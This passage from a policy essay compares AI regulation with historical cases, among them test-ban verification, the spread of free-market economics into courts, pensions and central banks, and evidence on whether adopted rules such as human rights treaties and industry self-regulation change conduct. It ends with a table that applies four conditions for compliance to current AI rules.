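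AI safety advocates also face rival experts, as the test-ban scientists did. A reader commenting on one of Leicht's essays made this comparison when discussing the weak standing of "independent" expert testimony about AI. Bengio and Hinton shared computing's highest prize with Yann LeCun, who has dismissed talk of extinction for years, so a legislator who doesn't want to act can cite a winner of the same prize. The ozone scientists escaped this problem when measurements settled the main dispute, but a measurement that settled the dispute about losing control of AI might come too late to be useful.

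The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It says that treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over industrial inputs such as chips. The objection is right about AI in general, since nobody could count every program, but it is weaker against limits on the largest training runs, because governments can count chips and power stations.

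Daley examines how such a limit might work between the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above a certain amount of computing before it started, and a joint body would compare records from the data centres with lists of chips. To confirm that a run stayed within its declared size, inspectors would want to know how the chips were connected and how busy they were. That information could also show how fast a country can gather computing power for a crisis, or how a leading company trains its models. Missile silos pose less of this problem because satellites can count them from outside. Daley compares AI partly with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

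These difficulties make one another worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, so its rival becomes less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring software doesn't necessarily help, because software that is better at detecting forbidden training runs is also better at inferring secrets from permitted data. More efficient training would also open a loophole, as with the computing threshold in the state laws. The test-ban negotiators faced the same quarrel over inspectors and the same kind of loophole, but the physics of explosions didn't change during their negotiations.

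Daley's most serious doubt is whether countries racing to build AI have the motive to cooperate that Cold War rivals had. Cold War agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it couldn't escape destruction, whereas a country that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the AI race has little reason to warn its rival about its training runs. American planners also hoped to gain an advantage from multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), but they lost it when the Soviet Union built its own within a few years. No one knows whether an AI lead would last longer, and an agreement is most plausible while both governments remain unsure.

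The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) suggests that small steps can prepare for agreements that aren't yet possible. For example, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out ways to detect hidden nuclear tests, and the monitoring system of the 1996 test ban treaty incorporated much of their work. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI. He wants companies, chip makers and independent scientists to run short, repeated trials that measure what a monitoring system catches and what secrets it leaks. He suggests that each country could begin on its own.

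## What became of economic doctrines that spread through training and networks?

The physicists and chemists wanted governments to sign particular agreements. After the Second World War, a group of free-market economists took the slower approach of trying to change what educated people assumed about the economy. Their ideas later reached finance ministries, courts, pension systems and central banks in dozens of countries, and researchers have since measured some of the results.

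### Hayek's plan

In 1944 Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist working in London, published *The Road to Serfdom*, which warned that state economic planning leads towards tyranny. His American publisher reprinted it three times in three weeks, and a book club distributed 600,000 copies of a condensed version (Dallas Fed, 1999). But academics turned cold towards him, and in 1945 British voters elected a Labour government that wanted many of the policies he had condemned.

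Hayek argued in his 1949 essay *The Intellectuals and Socialism* that intellectuals have little effect on the next vote but enormous influence over a longer period. By intellectuals he meant mainly "professional secondhand dealers in ideas", such as teachers, journalists, clergymen and broadcasters, who pass on opinions about subjects in which they aren't experts. He thought they favour ideas that fit their general picture of the world, so there is little point in arguing with them about one measure at a time. Socialists, in his view, had won them over by describing a future society worth working for. He urged believers in free markets to do the same, even if no politician would support their programme for years.

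Hayek had already started a club for the purpose. In April 1947 about 40 economists, historians and philosophers met at a hotel above Lake Geneva and founded the Mont Pelerin Society. It endorsed no party and existed mostly so that its members could argue in private. Other organisations dealt with the public. Antony Fisher, a British farmer who had read the condensed book, asked Hayek whether he should go into politics, and Hayek told him to reach the intellectuals instead. In 1955 Fisher founded the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) in London, which published pamphlets for students, teachers and journalists. The IEA (2016) has reprinted the condensed book and Hayek's essay in one volume.

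### What the network did, and what inflation did

By 1980 Margaret Thatcher was prime minister, Ronald Reagan was about to become president, and both admired Hayek and his fellow member Milton Friedman. Two histories from 2012 complicate the conclusion that the plan had worked.

Angus Burgin's *The Great Persuasion* shows that the society's early members disagreed about how far to trust markets. Several wanted a rebuilt liberalism that kept a substantial role for the state. Friedman, a Chicago economist who became the society's president in 1970, preferred a simpler and more radical version and promoted it publicly in a magazine column and later on television. The doctrine that politicians adopted around 1980 was therefore rather different from the one the founders had discussed in 1947. The society kept its members in touch and gave younger ones an audience, but did not hold them to a fixed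 programme.

Daniel Stedman Jones, in *Masters of the Universe*, gives a lot of credit to the think tanks and journalists who turned the ideas into proposals. But he denies that their success was inevitable and points to the economic crisis of the 1970s. British prices rose by about 24 per cent in 1975 while unemployment was also rising, although governments had been advised that they could reduce one by accepting more of the other. He also notes that parties of the left took the first steps. Jimmy Carter deregulated American airlines, and James Callaghan's Labour government began publishing targets for the money supply in 1976.

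That autumn Callaghan told his party's conference that a government could no longer spend its way out of a recession. Peter Jay, his son-in-law and the economics editor of The Times, had drafted the passage. A journalist had passed an economist's argument to a prime minister, which is almost exactly what Hayek had in mind. But the pound was also collapsing that week, and Callaghan's government was about to ask the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a loan.

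Inflation probably explains why governments gave up their old policies, and the network helps explain what they chose next, though that choice also depended partly on luck. Governments also had wage and price controls ready, and both Richard Nixon and Edward Heath tried them in the early 1970s. If the controls had worked, few politicians would have needed Friedman. He had also predicted in 1967 that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would break down once people came to expect inflation. When it did, he gained credibility that organising could not have given him.

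### A doctrine adopted and dropped

Friedman's best-known doctrine was monetarism, which holds that prices rise when the money supply grows too fast and that governments should keep its growth slow and steady. Peter Hall's *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993) uses Britain's experience of monetarism to distinguish three sizes of policy change. In the smallest, officials adjust a setting, such as the interest rate. In the next, they adopt a new instrument, such as a money supply target. In the largest, the government changes its goals, as Britain did when it put low inflation ahead of full employment.

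Hall found that officials could manage the first two kinds of policy change largely among themselves, but the third involved elections, the press and the financial markets. Most academic economists never converted to monetarism. In March 1981, 364 of them signed a letter saying that Thatcher's policy had no basis in economic theory. Haas's account, in which uncertain officials consult experts, doesn't fit this episode well because the politicians chose a minority of the experts and overruled the rest.

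The new target failed almost at once. In March 1980 the government aimed for its chosen measure of money to grow by 7 to 11 per cent over the following year, but it grew by more than 18 per cent. This was partly because the government's own free-market programme had removed controls on banks and on moving money abroad, so bank deposits swelled and the measure no longer tracked spending. Inflation still fell, from 18 per cent in 1980 to under 5 per cent in 1983, but it took high interest rates, a strong pound and about three million unemployed. Supporters of the targets had hoped for less hardship, because they expected workers to believe the published figures and ask for smaller pay rises. The government suspended the target in 1985 and soon dropped it. The US Federal Reserve gave up a similar experiment in 1982. Friedman conceded to the Financial Times in 2003 that targeting the quantity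 of money had not been a success.

After Britain gave up money-supply targets, governments of both parties kept low inflation as the first aim of monetary policy. In 1990, monetarism would have looked like a failure judged by the use of those targets, but a success judged by how finance ministers had come to fear inflation above all else.

### Two weeks of economics for judges

Henry Manne, an American law professor, taught decision-makers directly. From 1976 to the late 1990s, his Law and Economics Center ran a two-week course for federal judges at beachside hotels. The center paid the judges' expenses and invited their families. Businesses and conservative foundations supplied much of the money. Manne recalled that he wrote to eleven large corporations asking for $10,000 each, mainly citing what the course might do for antitrust law (the law against monopolies and price-fixing), and that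 all eleven paid.

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studied what the judges did after the course, which had trained 40 per cent of federal judges by 1990 and eventually almost half. Both Democratic and Republican appointees attended, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote a warm letter of thanks. The lecturers included Friedman and the much less conservative Paul Samuelson. One regular instructor observed, though, that the liberal economists were given topics where their politics hardly mattered, such as supply and demand.

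Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of other judges on the same court, in the same year, who attended at a different time. They left out judges who never attended, because those who sign up for economics may already like markets. The course was usually full until the late 1980s and took applicants in order, so the year a judge got in was partly chance. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so trained judges shouldn't have been getting different kinds of cases.

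The data covered about 200,000 appeal decisions and a million criminal sentences. After the course, judges used more of the vocabulary of economics in their opinions. They also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against labour and environmental regulators, which economists of this school had often criticised. They did not use more statistical language, and may have used less, so they seem to have adopted the concepts of economics but not the methods for testing them.

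Trained judges also became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and their sentences were roughly 20 per cent longer, even though the course barely covered criminal law. Learning to think in terms of incentives may have persuaded judges that harsher punishment deters crime, although it could also have made them worry about what prisons cost. The change was smaller, and statistically uncertain, for drug offences. Ash and colleagues connect this to lecturers like Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs.

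There are several reasons for caution. Every judge in the comparison eventually attended, so the method can only measure effects over the first few years. The change in vocabulary also faded. In an early draft covered by The Intercept (2018), the team wrote of a "sharp and sudden increase" in votes against the agencies. The later text adds that in some versions of the analysis judges were already moving in that direction during the three years before they attended, so some of the apparent effect may be a change of mind that led them to enrol. The claims have also become more modest. A 2022 summary by Ash and colleagues said that trained judges were more lenient in antitrust cases. Their 2026 abstract in the Quarterly Journal of Economics omits this finding, which rested on only about 100 cases. In another draft, they reported that untrained judges picked up economic language from trained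 colleagues, but they later found little evidence of such spillovers.

The center also kept sending judges material and inviting them to events after the course, and trained Republican appointees were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. So it is unclear how much of the effect came from the lectures and how much from these connections. This is still much better evidence than exists for most attempts to train officials, including the AI policy fellowships, whose evaluators have had to rely on what fellows say about themselves.

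The effect is easy to exaggerate. Ash and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that training raised the share of conservative votes in economic cases by 5 percentage points. Since 40 per cent of appeal judges attended the training, that would account for about a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. A good part of the rest presumably came from presidents choosing judges whose views they already knew.

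Manne's donors can't have got quite what they expected. He had used antitrust to raise the money, but that was the area where the study could measure least. The study did find an effect on prison sentences, which corporations had no obvious reason to pay for.

### Chile's pensions go abroad

Economists trained at Chicago had the most freedom to apply their ideas in Chile, where General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship put many of them in charge of the economy after 1973. A programme linking the University of Chicago with a university in Santiago had been training Chileans since the 1950s. In 1981 Chile replaced its public pensions, in which current workers paid for current pensioners, with individual accounts. Each worker had to put 10 per cent of wages into an account with a private company, which invested the money and charged a fee. José Piñera, the Harvard-trained labour minister, designed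 the scheme, which left the armed forces on their old pensions.

No other country followed until Peru in 1993, more than a decade later. Argentina and Colombia followed in 1994, and several neighbours soon after. The ILO, the UN's labour agency, dates the first cases in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union to 1998, when Hungary and Kazakhstan switched, and the last to 2014, in Armenia. In all, 30 countries switched, 14 in Latin America, 14 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and two in Africa. Social Protection and Human Rights' *Reversing Pension Privatizations* reports that the World Bank, the IMF and other lenders backed most of these changes, against the ILO's advice. The World Bank had made the general case in a 1994 book, *Averting the Old Age Crisis*.

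Kurt Weyland thinks lenders' pressure explains less of the spread of pension reform than people suppose. For *Bounded Rationality and Policy Diffusion* (2006), he studied how officials decided in Bolivia, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru. They rarely surveyed the world's pension systems. Chile's reform got their attention because it was bold and nearby, and a better but less striking system in a distant country would not have. They judged it on its early years, when its funds earned more than 10 per cent a year after inflation, partly because Chile was recovering from a deep slump, and they copied it fairly closely. Health care offered no single striking model, and health reforms spread much less. The officials seem to have learned from Chile's pension reform, but they relied on one case and too short a period, since it takes about 40 years to see what a pension system pays.

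According to the ILO's *Reversing Pension Privatization*, 18 of the 30 countries had fully or partly reversed the change by 2018. Critics of the private systems repeatedly cite three problems.

One problem was the cost of switching to individual pension accounts, which several governments had badly underestimated. When workers start paying into their own accounts, the state loses their contributions but still owes pensions to everyone who has retired or soon will. It has to cover the gap with taxes or borrowing for decades, and in Chile this cost several per cent of national income a year.

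Reformers also expected competition to push pension fund fees down, but most people don't shop around for a fund, and the companies competed largely by hiring sales agents. A yearly fee of 1 per cent of the balance reduces a person's savings after 40 years by about a fifth.

The most basic problem was coverage. A street trader or a maid without a contract has no employer to deduct 10 per cent, and may need the money this month. In countries where much of the workforce was informal, many people reached old age with little or nothing in their accounts. Reformers had expected workers to contribute more willingly once the money was visibly their own.

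Defenders of private pensions have reasonable answers to some of this. A reversal doesn't prove that a scheme was failing its members. Both Argentina and Hungary badly needed money when they took over their private pension funds, Argentina during the financial crisis of 2008 and Hungary in 2010. Some of the other reversals only reduced the share of wages going to private accounts. Public pensions in ageing countries may also be unable to pay the benefits promised, and they cover informal workers no better unless taxes fund them. In Chile, contributions of 10 per cent of wages were probably never enough to fund a good pension for people who had long gaps in work, retired at 60 or 65 and lived to 85. The ILO also took a side in the argument from the beginning, so its count of the laws is more trustworthy than its assessment of them.

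The World Bank's own evaluators, who can't be suspected of that bias, were also critical in 2006. They found that the Bank's concern with public finances had tended to obscure the aim of reducing poverty among old people. Chile itself kept the private pension companies, but in 2008 it added a tax-funded pension for people with small savings, and in 2025 it made employers contribute more.

### Why the same central bank law worked in some places

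Monetary targets had failed, but governments still wanted a way to commit themselves to low inflation, and economists offered one. A politician facing an election is tempted to let prices rise in exchange for a short boom. Workers and firms expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without much of the boom. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff suggested handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers then showed in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with hardly an exception. Dozens of governments changed their laws in the 1990s to make their central banks more independent.

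In *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues asked why the results differed so much. They assumed that high inflation was useful to somebody, for example because the central bank was printing money to lend to the government's friends. Those who benefited are still there after a new law passes. Advisers, by contrast, often treat a bad policy as a mistake that better information will correct.

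Their model has a politician and a lobby that pays for inflation. The inflation that results is

inflation = [α − (λη + ρ) / (1 − λ)] / β, or zero if that is negative.

Here α is what the lobby gains from inflation, β is how fast that gain shrinks, and η is the harm to citizens. ρ is the extra penalty that an independent central bank imposes on a politician who wants inflation. λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much courts, parliaments and elections force the politician to care about citizens.

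Suppose α is 10, β is 1, η is 2, and the reform raises ρ from 0 to 2. With no constraints on politicians (λ = 0), inflation falls only from 10 to 8, because the lobby can cheaply pay the politician to put up with the new obstacle. At λ = 0.6, it falls from 7 to 2. At λ = 0.9, it was already zero before the reform and stays there. The reform therefore lowers inflation most in countries where constraints are strong enough to make politicians obey it but too weak to keep inflation low without it.

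Acemoglu and colleagues checked this against data from 52 countries between 1972 and 2005. They left out Africa and the former communist countries, where reforms were hard to interpret or coincided with many other reforms.

| Limits on the executive | Countries | Inflation after the reform | Public spending after the reform | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8 | No clear change in most tests | No clear change in most tests | Guatemala, where inflation kept drifting up |
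| Intermediate | 25 | Fell | Rose in several tests, by about 5% of national income in the long run | Colombia |
| Strong | 19 | No clear change | No clear change | Britain, where inflation was already low |

Zimbabwe, which was outside the sample, is the extreme case. After an IMF mission pressed for reform, a 1995 law gave the country's central bank more autonomy and made controlling inflation its only goal. Robert Mugabe's government then produced one of the worst hyperinflations in history because he had run out of other ways to pay the army and his supporters.

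The spending column shows what Acemoglu and colleagues call the seesaw effect. If a reform blocks one way of doing favours and the people who want them are still powerful, the politician will look for another way. In the 1970s, after a disputed election, the Colombian president Misael Pastrana broadened his support by having the central bank lend cheaply to chosen firms. In the mid-1990s, Ernesto Samper needed support just as badly after it came out that he had received money from a drug cartel. By then the central bank was independent, so he raised public employees' wages and military spending instead. Inflation didn't take off, because the bank kept money tight. In the model, citizens can end up worse off than before the reform if the second method is more wasteful than the first.

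The statistical evidence is weaker than the idea. Acemoglu and colleagues say that they found correlations, not proof of cause. Governments often make the central bank independent as part of a larger package against inflation, and in several countries inflation was already falling before they did so. In a comment published with the paper, Alesina reported that the main results for the full sample are no longer statistically significant without one country, Argentina. When he moved some countries from the intermediate group to the weak one, inflation fell in the weak group instead. David Romer, the other commentator, also doubted that the pattern would hold up in general. He still thought the paper well worth reading for its basic insight, and observed that if a country has bad policies because nobody respects the law, passing another law is unlikely to help.

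Turkey's later history supports Romer's point better than the regressions do. The country made its central bank independent in 2001, and inflation fell from over 50 per cent to single figures within a few years. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three of the bank's governors in under two years, starting in July 2019. He didn't need to abolish the bank's independence once he could choose who ran it. Official inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022. Romelli (2021) finds that central bank independence still varies considerably between countries and has come under pressure where populist movements are strong.

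### How far a trained person's decision reaches

In all these cases, the people who had learned the doctrine applied it fairly faithfully. Chile's economists built the accounts they had planned, Colombia's central bankers resisted inflation, and judges voted differently after their training. The results differed because some of these actions depended more on what other people did next. A judge's ruling takes effect when the judge signs it, and very few appeal rulings go to a higher court. A minister who creates pension accounts still depends on employers to register their workers and on workers to have money to spare. A central banker depends on a president, who could find another source of favours or replace the central banker.

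The economists had assumed regular jobs with payrolls, customers who compare fees, and politicians who obey the law, which were all more common in Chicago than in the countries that adopted their advice. A short course can't create these conditions, so where they were missing, better-trained economists would probably have written a more elegant law with much the same result.

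## When does an adopted rule change what people do?

A government can benefit from a rule it has no intention of following. Zimbabwe's government passed a central bank law under pressure from the IMF and later printed money anyway. Adopting a rule is usually easier than changing conduct, and it wins approval at once, whereas outsiders may not notice a change in conduct. Researchers have looked for gaps between rules and conduct in companies, development projects, human rights and dangerous industries, and have measured them in a few cases.

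### Having the rule without the result

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many policies and departments that hardly affect their daily work. They argued that organisations depend on people, such as funders and the public, who can't easily judge that work but expect a respectable organisation to have things like a written plan or a safety office. Having these brings in money and trust. Following every such rule closely might get in the way of the work, so the organisation lets its practice differ from its rules, which is called decoupling. Inspections would expose this gap, and Meyer and Rowan observed that organisations rely instead on "a logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job.

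Share buybacks are a simple example. A company's share price usually rises when it announces that it will buy back some of its shares. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found in 2001 that many large American companies announced buybacks and then bought few shares or none.

Decoupling, where a company adopts a policy but doesn't follow it, isn't always dishonest. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Where local managers responded to outside pressure without coordination from head office, some ignored company policy on purpose, but elsewhere the gap between policy and practice developed without anyone intending it. An AI company's safety team could likewise write a sincere policy that its product teams never fully learn to apply.

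An organisation can also follow a rule faithfully without achieving its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this gap deserves more attention as organisations face growing pressure to be accountable and transparent. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, makes businesses warn people about chemicals known to cause cancer or birth defects. Private citizens can sue businesses that fail to warn people and keep part of the penalty, so businesses post warnings almost everywhere, including in car parks. Shoppers who see the same warning everywhere learn little from it, though some manufacturers have removed a chemical to avoid the label.

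A rule-maker may have to choose which of these failures to risk. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, discuss Wijen's article on sustainability standards, subtitled in part "trading off compliance and achievement". If a standard tells coffee farmers exactly what to do, inspectors can easily check compliance, but the prescribed methods won't suit every farm. A looser standard lets farmers adapt their methods, but it also gives them room to cheat. A law that listed exact tests for AI models would involve the same trade-off.

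Poor countries often copy the laws, offices and organisation charts of countries whose governments work well. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) calls this "isomorphic mimicry" when the copied forms hide that the state still can't do the job. Uganda's anti-corruption laws have earned almost full marks in international ratings, yet its courts rarely convict senior officials. Donors encourage this copying because it is easier to count money spent and reforms under way than to find out whether anything works better, as Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps* explains.

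Pritchett and colleagues also warn against expecting too much of a new institution too soon, because an agency that fails at an impossible task loses the support it needs to improve. A safety institute that copied the name of Britain's but didn't hire comparable testers could run into both problems.

### What happens after a government signs a human rights treaty

Human rights treaties are a hard test of whether rules change conduct, because the countries that sign them have little reason to police each other. If a country breaks a trade agreement, its partners can retaliate, but they lose nothing directly when it tortures its own citizens.

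In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) used nearly 40 years of data from 166 countries on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. She asked whether countries that joined a treaty did what it required, and whether they behaved better than expected given their wealth, wars and level of democracy.

Countries that had ratified human rights treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't, but many of them violated the treaties. After Hathaway controlled for other influences, ratification was often associated with worse conduct than expected, and she found no treaty that was reliably associated with better conduct. In fully democratic countries, however, ratification did seem to be associated with better practices. She suggested that ratifying a treaty lets a government express a position, and that if other countries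 reward the position and hardly anyone checks whether the government complies, ratifying can relieve the pressure for real change.

Comparisons like this are difficult because countries that sign treaties differ from countries that don't (a problem called selection). Even treaties that do nothing will look harmful if governments with bad records sign them to quiet critics, or effective if governments that already behave well sign because they wouldn't have to change anything. Allowing for wealth and war removes only part of the problem, since nobody can measure everything that leads a government to sign. Hathaway accepted that countries with worse practices might be keener to ratify, and that people may hear more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

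Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks raised such objections in 2003, arguing that ratification is one step in a long process and that a country may start changing its laws years before it and continue for years afterwards. A study that treats ratification as the start of a treaty's effect could miss much of that effect. They also opposed Hathaway's suggestion to make treaties harder to join, because it would shut out governments that membership might gradually change.

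In 2014 Christopher Fariss showed that human rights monitors had become stricter over the decades, so the same conduct earned a worse score than it once would have. After he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the convention against torture had better records than those that had not. Hathaway's finding that ratification can go with worse behaviour may therefore owe a good deal to stricter monitoring.

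Even an insincere promise can later change what a government does. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) studied government repression between 1976 and 1999. They agreed that many governments ratify human rights treaties for show and sometimes treat people worse afterwards. But governments treated people better where citizens had more ties to international campaign groups. A government that has publicly promised not to torture finds it harder to say that torture is nobody else's business, and campaigners can quote the promise back at it.

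In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons found that treaties improved rights on average, especially in the many countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. She explained the pattern by asking who inside a country would use the treaty. People in a stable democracy mostly have their rights already, and people in a secure dictatorship can't safely demand them. People in the countries in between have a reason to organise and some chance of winning. Acemoglu and colleagues found much the same pattern for central bank laws.

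The groups that used the treaties included lawyers, women's organisations and opposition politicians. In Japan, one of Simmons's cases, the government had to pass an equal employment law before it could ratify the UN convention on women's rights in 1985. The law would have looked like a token gesture at the time, because it only asked employers to try to treat women equally in hiring and promotion. Women's groups kept campaigning for something stronger, and in 1997 parliament turned the request into a ban on discrimination.

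Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, were more pessimistic about the countries that most need help. They noted growing evidence that treaties work best in stable or emerging democracies or where citizens' groups are strong, conditions that the worst abusers may not meet. So these scholars agree that signing a treaty does little in a secure dictatorship, but disagree about how much it does elsewhere.

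The average effect of treaties is still in doubt. Chilton and Posner (2018) compare the research on treaties with research on income and democracy. Economists had long thought that growing richer made countries more democratic, until a simple change in the statistical analysis removed the connection. Research on treaties could have the same problem, because a country that has been growing freer for 50 years will probably have signed some treaties during that time.

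### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry already had a poor reputation, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Its American trade association responded in 1989 by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Every member had to accept six codes containing over 100 management practices.

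The codes mostly covered what companies had to organise rather than what they had to achieve. One required continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a company could arguably have complied by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which by the late 1990s had never expelled a member for falling short. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified the temptation for each company to enjoy the better reputation and leave the effort to others.

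In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the programme with records from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type.

The companies that joined the programme were larger and better known, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox found no sign that membership made companies clean up faster. In their main comparison, members improved more slowly than other companies. That difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company with itself over time, so they were more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

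The industry's toxic emissions nearly halved over the period. Companies outside Responsible Care cut their emissions faster after 1990, while members kept cutting at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards companies that hadn't joined. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may have done better on accidents, which destroy a company's own property. Estimates for the years before 2002 suggest that it reduced accidents, though the size of the effect varies enormously with the method.

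From 2005, Responsible Care members had to be certified by an outside body. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports King's view that successful schemes need impartial checks and some outside power to discipline members, and mentions a federal report that credited his research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. In later research, however, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

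The likely reason is that the certifiers examined management systems, and a plant can have an excellent procedure for reducing waste and still produce a lot of it. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), published by the trade association, the American Chemistry Council, reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It doesn't compare them with companies outside the programme, so it doesn't show whether the programme caused the cut.

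### How nuclear operators inspect one another

After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American nuclear companies also set up a programme of their own, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considered it a surprising success. His title refers to the possibility that another accident at any one plant would close them all.

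The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described in its 2011 report how INPO worked. A team of about 20, many of them employees of other nuclear companies, inspected every site every two years, in a process that took five or six weeks. INPO then graded each plant from 1 to 5, and once a year its president read the grades to the 26 company heads in private. Anyone whose plant had scored a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades, and charged badly run plants more.

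INPO could not close a reactor, but it could report problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could. From late 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers were sleeping on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. An industry panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several senior executives lost their jobs.

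In the following decades, emergency shutdowns became much rarer and workers' exposure to radiation fell. It is uncertain how much of this INPO caused, because every American nuclear company belonged to it, leaving no non-members to compare with, and the NRC had tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Neither body noticed in time that acid was eating through the top of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found a large hole in 2002.

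Critics also question how independent the NRC has been. The watchdog group POGO accused it of giving in to the industry and quoted an NRC official's 1987 remark, "Who the hell is regulating who?" The NRC and INPO remain close, and they jointly prepared the NRC's 2026 report on nuclear safety, *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. INPO keeps its grades secret, so the public can't check whether anyone is acting on them.

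Offshore oil companies had no such inspections. Their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, wrote safety standards while also lobbying against regulation, and the US government adopted many of the standards as law. An industry representative told the commission that these standards had become the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already manage. Federal rules had no meaningful requirements for testing the cement that seals a well, and bad cement contributed to the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies drilled in both. The waters differ, but the commission thought company cultures and regulation explained the gap better than any danger inherent in drilling.

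California's SB 53 takes a similar risk by making AI companies follow frameworks they write themselves.

### Four conditions, and how good the evidence is

A rule is more likely to change conduct if somebody can observe the conduct, an outsider can penalize violations, a group inside the country gains from enforcing the rule, and people have the means to comply. Some of these conditions matter more than others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

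The best evidence about observation comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. At some plants, chosen at random, Esther Duflo and colleagues had the regulator assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and have some of their readings checked again. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and that the plants cut their pollution. The certification of Responsible Care suggests that observation is of little use if inspectors check paperwork rather than the emissions that do the harm.

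There is also good evidence that penalties matter. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for a safety inspection with similar ones it hadn't. The inspected workplaces, which faced fines for any violations, had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries. INPO and the offshore death rates also suggest that penalties matter, but many other things could explain part of either result. Both experiments concerned ordinary dangers that an inspector can see, so we can't infer from them how large a penalty would make a company give up a very profitable product.

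Most of the evidence that domestic groups matter comes from several statistical studies and detailed histories of human rights. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because countries with strong citizens' groups probably differ in other ways that also improve conduct. But the mechanism is plausible, since an official with many duties will usually enforce the rule that somebody keeps complaining about.

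Many rules have been affordable to follow, such as the Montreal Protocol, which manufacturers could obey by selling other chemicals. But affordability is the hardest condition to test, because governments and companies mostly agree to rules they can afford to follow. George Downs and colleagues pointed out in 1996 that countries may obey most treaties because those treaties require little more than the countries would have done anyway. Perfect compliance can therefore be a sign that a treaty changed very little.

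### Applying the conditions to AI

The table applies the four conditions to the main kinds of AI rule.

| | Company frameworks | US state laws | EU AI Act | Safety institutes without legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can somebody observe the conduct? | Partly: companies publish policies and some test results, but outsiders rarely see training | Partly: the state gets summaries and incident reports, under a narrow definition of an incident | Largely: the Commission can demand documents and test models | Partly: they can test models that companies share |
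| Can an outsider impose a cost? | Mainly bad publicity, except where a law makes the framework binding | Yes, but small: up to $1m in California, and up to $3m for repeat violations in New York | Yes: up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or removal from the market | No |
| Does a group gain from enforcement? | Watchdogs do, but have no power to enforce | Watchdogs and whistleblowers do, but only the attorney general can sue under SB 53 | No obvious group | No, since there is nothing to enforce |
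| Is compliance affordable? | Yes for testing; pausing alone is very costly | Yes: much of it is existing practice | Probably, though removing a model from the market would be costly | Yes |
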